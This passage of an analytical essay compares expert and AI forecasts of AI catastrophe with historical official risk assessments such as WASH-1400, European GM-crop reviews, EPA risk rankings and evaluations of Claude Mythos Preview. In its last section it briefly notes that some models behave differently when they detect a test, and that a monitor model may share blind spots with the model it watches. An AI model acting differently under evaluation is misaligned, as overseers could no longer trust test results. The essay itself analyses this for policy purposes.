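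Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI now had dangerous abilities and that governments would soon act. Others expected such voluntary restraint to make government action unnecessary. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because both models were already out.

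The panel's forecasts of both risks and benefits depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in the next survey, experts associated rapid progress with benefits including a ten-year rise in life expectancy. A government that slowed AI down would give up some of these benefits, so even a fivefold rise in the risk of catastrophe is not enough to show that slowing down is worthwhile.

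Probabilities for the scenarios are also hard to obtain. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its first account of these probabilities. It had asked panellists to predict which scenario their fellow panellists would later choose, but had reported the answers as the probability of each scenario.

The AI models are more pessimistic than the experts about 2050, though their forecasts range from 1.5% to 7.5%. They now do very well on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin too small to be statistically significant. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, warns that nobody yet knows how well this success carries over to less ordinary questions, such as what would happen if a government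 adopted a certain policy. The models also learned from years of human argument about catastrophe, so their forecasts aren't really independent of it.

### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) thinks forecasters may disagree less than it seems from their numbers. A single probability can hide whether an outcome is random or people just know little about it.

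Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls belief. Only two sides are certainly blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. A reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from ignorance and would disappear if the other sides were visible.

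For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% between certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is then C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates probability as C / (C + N). He applies this to the original estimates from the adversarial collaboration, 0.1% and 25%:

| | C | N | I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
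| A possible sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50.05% |
| A possible concerned participant | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 0.05% | 99.85% |

These two people see equally strong evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how much evidence there is that it won't. If so, discussing the reasons not to expect a catastrophe would help them more than repeating the reasons to expect one.

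But Lohn invented these figures to show what is mathematically possible, and he concedes that the groups' stated reasons suggest their levels of belief differ too. Ordinary probability also seems able to handle the die. A forecaster can say "one in three, though my estimate could end up anywhere from one in six to four in six once I see the other sides", which gives the same information.

Combining several experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert assigns a 15% belief to catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, the standard rules give a combined belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. If both instead assign the remainder to no catastrophe, one rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility, while another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming.

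A minister would also struggle to use the result. If belief is 0.05% and plausibility 99.85%, the break-even probability of almost any precaution falls between them. The range is a good reason to gather more evidence, but it doesn't help the minister decide what to do in the meantime. Lohn also expects that great ignorance could produce alarmingly high plausibility figures and lead to more aggressive policy.

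His practical advice doesn't depend on the mathematics. He suggests that officials who ask experts for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Asking this takes almost no effort, and it would have been useful to ask the 22 participants both questions in 2023.

### When ordinary citizens deliberate

Specialists with a reputation to defend may be unusually stubborn. Deliberative polls instead test whether members of the public change their minds after learning about a subject and discussing it. Organisers survey a broadly representative sample, give participants balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the subject in small moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

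The method has brought people closer on other subjects. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters for a long weekend. Democrats and Republicans moved closer on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and came to feel more warmly about each other. This is consistent with Sunstein's group polarisation, which occurs among like-minded people, because Fishkin's groups were mixed.

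The best-known deliberative poll on AI took place online in October 2023, when Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants generally thought somewhat better of AI's effects afterwards. However, the forum was about how chatbots should behave, and discussing whether a chatbot should offer relationship advice may not change people's fear of extinction. Meta also had an obvious stake in the subject, though Stanford's researchers analysed the results.

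Citizens' assemblies produce recommendations more often than they measure changes in opinion. In early 2024, 60 randomly selected people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing AI and wrote recommendations for European policy. A joint text like theirs shows what the group was willing to accept, but not how much any of them changed their views to reach agreement.

No published forum seems to have asked a representative group of citizens to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe before and after hearing both sides. The Harvard event asked for estimates twice, but its audience chose to come. A better study would also survey similar people who hadn't attended, and question everyone again some months later, since views formed in a friendly group of strangers may not last once people return to their usual company.

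## What happened when official risk assessments entered public disputes

When a government publishes a risk assessment during a public dispute, many of the people it addresses have money or a cause at stake. They have not agreed to listen, unlike the people with whom forecasters and members of citizens' assemblies discuss a risk. Governments have published assessments during long disputes over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and pollution. Those cases give some idea of what an assessment of AI could achieve, although researchers seldom measured opinion just before and just after publication.

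### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its opponents' favourite document was a 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government laboratory, which estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. A 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths, and the commission withheld it until a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that one senior official hoped a new study would "bury" the old one by showing how unlikely such an accident was.

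In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400. Large power reactors had not melted down often enough to give a rate, so Rasmussen's team calculated the probability of a meltdown from smaller failures. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from a system's failure to its possible causes, such as broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors, whose frequency engineers can estimate. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of one kind of accident, and adding up all the branches that end in a melted core gives the total probability of a meltdown.

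Suppose that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and that either of two pumps can then cool the core. If each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million years. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that a single fire disables both pumps, cooling fails about 11 times in 10,000, and a meltdown is about 11 times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a risk estimate that leaves it out can be far too low.

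The August 1974 draft of the Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times the roughly one in a million that experts had been assuming. But it also estimated that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. The press release for the final version, in October 1975, stressed this reassuring finding. It put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, and compared nuclear power favourably with other hazards whose death rates were far better known.

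Scientists and campaigners attacked the calculations, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) offered a rival evaluation. Morris Udall, a senior congressman, expressed misgivings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation in 1975, then appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. They included a member of the power industry's research institute and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had criticised the study.

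Lewis's group reported in September 1978. It praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. Lewis told the commission that the executive summary was a public statement that reactors were safe rather than a summary. On 18 January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable, as its chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress. It kept the method, and staff could still use the trees to compare two designs if they took account of Lewis's criticisms, but they could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for a decision.

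That distinction was sensible, but reactions to the withdrawal didn't reflect it. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme broadcast days later, called the withdrawal a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear energy. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* reports that a future head of reactor regulation at the agency thought the withdrawal had "a chilling effect on the staff".

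Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small loss of coolant that its operators misunderstood. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk while regulators were concentrating on huge pipe breaks. Official inquiries called for more risk assessments of this kind, and by 1982 the commission was using them to review licences and decide what to inspect.

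The study therefore failed at the job its sponsors had given it. Wellock writes that public support for nuclear power eroded throughout the 1970s, though nobody seems to have isolated the study's effect, and support might have fallen faster without it. Regulators did learn something new from the study, but only because its analysts went through the possible failures one by one instead of asking experts how safe reactors were.

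### Genetically modified crops

Critics of WASH-1400 could point to real errors in it. No comparable errors have come to light in European assessments of genetically modified crops, but those assessments did no better at persuading the public.

The EU set up the European Food Safety Authority in 2002, after the "mad cow" scandal damaged trust in food regulators. Its scientists compare each genetically modified crop with a conventional counterpart. They look for differences in composition, for toxins and allergens, and for effects on wildlife. The company that wants to sell the crop supplies most of the data.

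In 2009 the authority concluded that MON 810, a maize that produces its own insecticide, was as safe to eat as ordinary maize and unlikely to harm the environment. It also repeatedly found that national bans on the crop had no scientific justification. France banned its cultivation in 2008 and Germany did so in 2009. In March 2009 the EU's governments voted down a proposal to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans. In 2010 the European Commission summarised a decade of research by more than 400 independent groups and concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. The share of Europeans who told EU pollsters they worried about genetically modified organisms in food rose from 62% in 2005 to 66% in 2010. A 2019 survey put the share at 27%, but it asked people to pick their main worries from a list, so the figures aren't comparable.

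In 2015 the EU stopped requiring a scientific reason for banning the cultivation of genetically modified crops. A new law let governments ban it on grounds such as land use or farm policy, and within months 17 countries and four regions had used the law. The EU kept importing millions of tonnes of modified soya for animal feed, under approvals based on the authority's assessments. The assessments greatly influenced trade but had very little effect on what Europeans thought or what their farmers grew.

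One reason is that they didn't address what many people were asking. Around 2000, Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and their colleagues ran 55 focus groups in five European countries. Participants wanted to know why anyone needed these crops, who would profit, and whether the authorities would admit a mistake, none of which a feeding trial can answer. The authority also had a problem with trust. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors found that it was not adequately managing its experts' conflicts of interest.

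Britain had more success with a narrower question, whether growing herbicide-tolerant modified crops harmed farmland wildlife. From 1999 researchers planted half of each trial field with these crops and half with conventional ones, then counted the weeds and insects, while the industry held off commercial planting. Modified beet and oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the conventional crops, and modified maize was better. In 2004 ministers refused the beet and oilseed rape and approved the maize with conditions, though its developer soon abandoned it as uneconomic. The trials didn't end the argument about modified food, but they did shape the government's decisions on these crops. Ministers had said in advance that they would wait for the results, and they then acted on them, though the results partly favoured each side.

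### Expert rankings and public worries

WASH-1400 and the crop assessments each dealt with one technology. In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked about 75 of his staff to compare 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illness, damage to nature, and losses such as ruined materials, and did not try to combine the rankings. EPA published the results as *Unfinished Business* (1987). In *Comparative Risk Analysis in the 1990s*, Davies describes a meeting about how to release the report, at which somebody suggested giving it to Congress in a plain brown wrapper with no author's name.

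The nervousness is easy to understand. EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) put the staff's judgements beside opinion polls from 1984 to 1986:

| Problem | EPA staff's estimate of the risk | Public concern |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High |
| Accidents at chemical plants | Medium or low | High |
| Pesticide residues on food | High or medium | Medium |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low |
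| Global warming | High for nature and welfare | Low |

The agency's effort matched the public's list of risks more closely than the staff's list. In the same polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health. The public seems to have judged how bad the waste was for people living beside a dump, while the staff added up harm across the whole country, so the difference between the lists doesn't show that the public was foolish.

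The ranking also did not show which budgets to cut. The staff had ranked the risk that remained under existing controls. RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, noted the agency's own caveat that some risks may have been low because the agency was working on them. In the break-even rule's terms, the staff had estimated p × L but left out e and C. A large risk that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less money than a small one with a cheap remedy.

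Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked outside experts to check the work. In the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990), the 39 experts praised the staff for making the comparison, but thought the data too poor for a firm ranking and declined to produce one of their own. They advised the agency to spend where it could reduce risk most. They also wrote that science should not be the only basis for policy, since public worries partly reflect values such as justice.

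Neither document changed the public's ranking of risks much. *Comparing perceptions of risk* cites a March 1990 US poll in which 66% called hazardous waste sites a very serious problem, against 17% for radon, a radioactive gas in homes that the experts placed among the larger health risks. By then 48% called climate change very serious, although it had come last of 15 problems in the earlier polls. But the polls asked different questions, and the hot, dry American summer of 1988 probably raised concern more than an EPA report did.

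Official risk comparisons had a small effect on policy. GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended in *Environmental Protection* (1991) that Congress consider relative risk when funding EPA, but later closed the recommendation as not implemented. In 2000 an official told a Senate committee that EPA compared risks when it chose research topics and decided which toxic air pollutants to tackle first. The agency had also spent about a million dollars a year helping states, towns and tribes make their own comparisons. But the official said the agency would probably never set priorities mechanically from a ranking, because laws imposed deadlines and communities had a right to a response.

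That was due partly to bureaucratic inertia and partly to democracy. Shifrin, in *Not by Risk Alone*, a Yale Law Journal article written at the height of the enthusiasm, saw advantages in budgeting by risk but warned that it could shift power from Congress to the president's budget office. A ranking can look like a neutral fact even when it depends on someone's judgment about how to weigh different harms, such as damage to oyster beds and cases of cancer.

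### The International AI Safety Reports

The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio has led two full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The panel gave technical feedback, but the experts had the final say over the content. The experts who write the UN's climate reports have less freedom, because governments approve the summaries line by line.

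The experts review published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well safeguards work. They don't calculate an overall probability of catastrophe, so there is no single figure for critics to discredit in the way they discredited WASH-1400's. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out that they don't make specific policy recommendations either. This protects their independence, but it also lets a government welcome the report without doing anything.

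Several governments have done roughly that. The first edition came out shortly before the Paris summit at which Vice-President Vance put opportunity ahead of safety. The second was meant to inform a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), but that isn't evidence that ministers changed anything. China is on the list of countries that nominated panel members for the second edition, but the United States, which backed the first, is not.

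The best evidence that the international report was used comes from California. Governor Newsom's expert group, whose recommendations shaped SB 53, drew on the 2025 edition in its own report, including that edition's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The international report probably had some influence on the law, though California's experts knew the research well and might have reached the same conclusions without it.

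Journalists have used the reports mainly as a source of warnings, as in Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*. Fox makes more interesting use of them in *5 Takes on Mythos* by comparing editions, noting that the 2025 edition discussed AI's part in cyberattacks largely as a hypothetical, while the 2026 edition could describe real incidents. Readers who disagree about where AI is heading can at least see what changed in a year. Nobody seems to have studied whether either edition changed anyone's mind.

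### Claude Mythos Preview

An annual report is too slow to inform a dispute about a particular model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, citing a leap in its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, called on policymakers to act urgently. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an observer who suspected Mythos was "overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't test it. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, whose explainer about Mythos some people thought alarmist, answered in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50".

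Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, described an improvement over earlier models, mainly in simulated attacks that take many steps. Both sides of the debate could quote the result. The journalist Tom Quinn concluded that the question was still open, since the institute couldn't tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

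Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's abilities, made more progress in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by considering separately how well Mythos finds software flaws and how well it exploits known ones.

Epoch combined about 15 tests of how well models exploit flaws into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch also explained why some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models. Some had used results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, and others had relied on tests that were too easy to show a difference.

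The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. That rise may partly reflect the money spent on the search. Anthropic had put in up to $100 million of free use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Epoch concluded that the practical gain was unclear, and that it probably lay more in weeding out false alarms and judging which flaws mattered than in finding flaws.

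Epoch's review was about as good as an outside review gets. It showed that people who seemed to disagree were often discussing different questions, and it identified errors on each side. But Epoch published it too late to affect the decision, on 11 June, nine weeks after the announcement and two days after Anthropic had released a stronger successor, Claude Mythos 5. There is no sign that the review influenced the American government's restrictions on Anthropic's models on 12 June.

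### When assessment helped

None of these assessments is known to have calmed the public. They helped most when officials had a decision to make and had not yet committed to an answer. The British crop trials are one example, and the ozone layer is a larger one. Thomas told EPA Journal in 1987 that scientists from his agency and around the world had reached a broad consensus on the risk, which negotiators then used to frame a treaty. The Montreal Protocol, signed that year, requires governments to reconsider its limits at least every four years based on new assessments, and they have tightened the limits several times. Chemical companies also helped by developing substitutes, which lowered C while the estimate of p × L rose.

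Tying a risk assessment to a decision isn't enough to settle a dispute if people reject the grounds on which the decision is made. EU law tied approvals of genetically modified crops to safety assessments from the start, but governments voted against the assessments' conclusions because their voters' objections went beyond safety.

The assessors' independence mattered. Rasmussen was an outsider, but he worked for an agency that wanted a reassuring answer and helped decide how his results reached the public. Lewis's group was more persuasive because it included people from both sides and criticized the study without rejecting it. The European authority's scientists could reach their own conclusions, but they depended on companies for data, and critics repeatedly pointed this out.

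The NRC would have lost much less trust by admitting uncertainty than it did by hiding it. Engineers could forgive a wide range of error in the first study of its kind, but they objected to a summary that presented rough estimates beside well-measured death rates as if both were equally reliable. This is consistent with the experiments in which officials who gave a numerical range lost very little trust.

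### Ammunition for both sides

Some scholars doubt that better assessments would help. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that nature is so complex that credible evidence can support several positions at once. A geneticist may see a genetically modified plant as a small, well-understood change, while an ecologist sees a new organism in a field full of other species. Each side hires its own experts, and people argue about statistics when their disagreement is about what kind of farming they want. Sarewitz would have them settle the dispute over values first, through politics, and then ask scientists how to achieve the chosen goals.

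In earlier disputes, advocates used official risk assessments to support their own positions. Nuclear power's defenders quoted WASH-1400's low risk figures, and its opponents cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later withdrawal of its endorsement of the report's executive summary. Louisiana State University's law school, which keeps a copy of the EPA's *Unfinished Business* online, says that people who wanted every environmental protection to pass a cost-benefit test used the report as a "cudgel". Publishing an assessment can also alarm people who had never thought about the danger, as precautionary advice did in some experiments on mobile phones.

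But governments tend to commission assessments when a dispute is already bitter, so bitterness afterwards doesn't show that the assessment caused it. France and Germany would probably have resisted modified maize even if nobody had assessed it. Opponents can also cite evidence from outside official assessments. In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported that rats fed on modified maize developed large tumours. The journal retracted the paper the following year because the results were inconclusive, but campaigners went on citing it. Without official assessors to examine the study, people would have had less chance of finding out what was wrong with it. Sarewitz is probably right that an assessment can't settle a conflict of values, but he is less convincing on whether it usually makes one worse.

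### How far the old cases apply to AI

Rasmussen's method applies only partly to AI. His team knew how often pumps and valves failed. Nobody has comparable failure rates for an AI system's goals, and some models, unlike pumps, behave differently when they detect a test. A fault tree for an AI catastrophe would therefore give an even less reliable estimate than the figure of one in 17,000. Drawing the tree might still reveal a common cause that defeats several safeguards at once. For example, a company that uses one model to monitor another may find that both have the same blind spot.

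The dispute over crops more closely resembles disputes over many of AI's immediate harms. An official who responds with safety test results when people resent losing their jobs repeats the European regulators' mistake. The environmental rankings are least useful as a guide to existential risk, because specialists on AI catastrophe, unlike EPA's staff, can't broadly agree on which problems are large.

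AI assessors also face two difficulties that earlier risk assessors mostly avoided. They often need a company's permission to examine a model, and they can't publish everything they find, because a full account of how a model breaks into software would help criminals. The public then has to trust a summary, and the summary was the weakest part of WASH-1400.

The greatest difference between AI and the earlier cases may be speed. The regulator partly withdrew the Reactor Safety Study more than three years after its publication, and reactors had changed little by then. Epoch took only nine weeks, but the model it reviewed was already out of date. To affect a release, assessors would need access before the announcement, and somebody would have to decide beforehand what each result would mean, as companies try to do with their capability thresholds. British ministers could wait for the crop trials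 because the industry had agreed not to plant until the trials were over.
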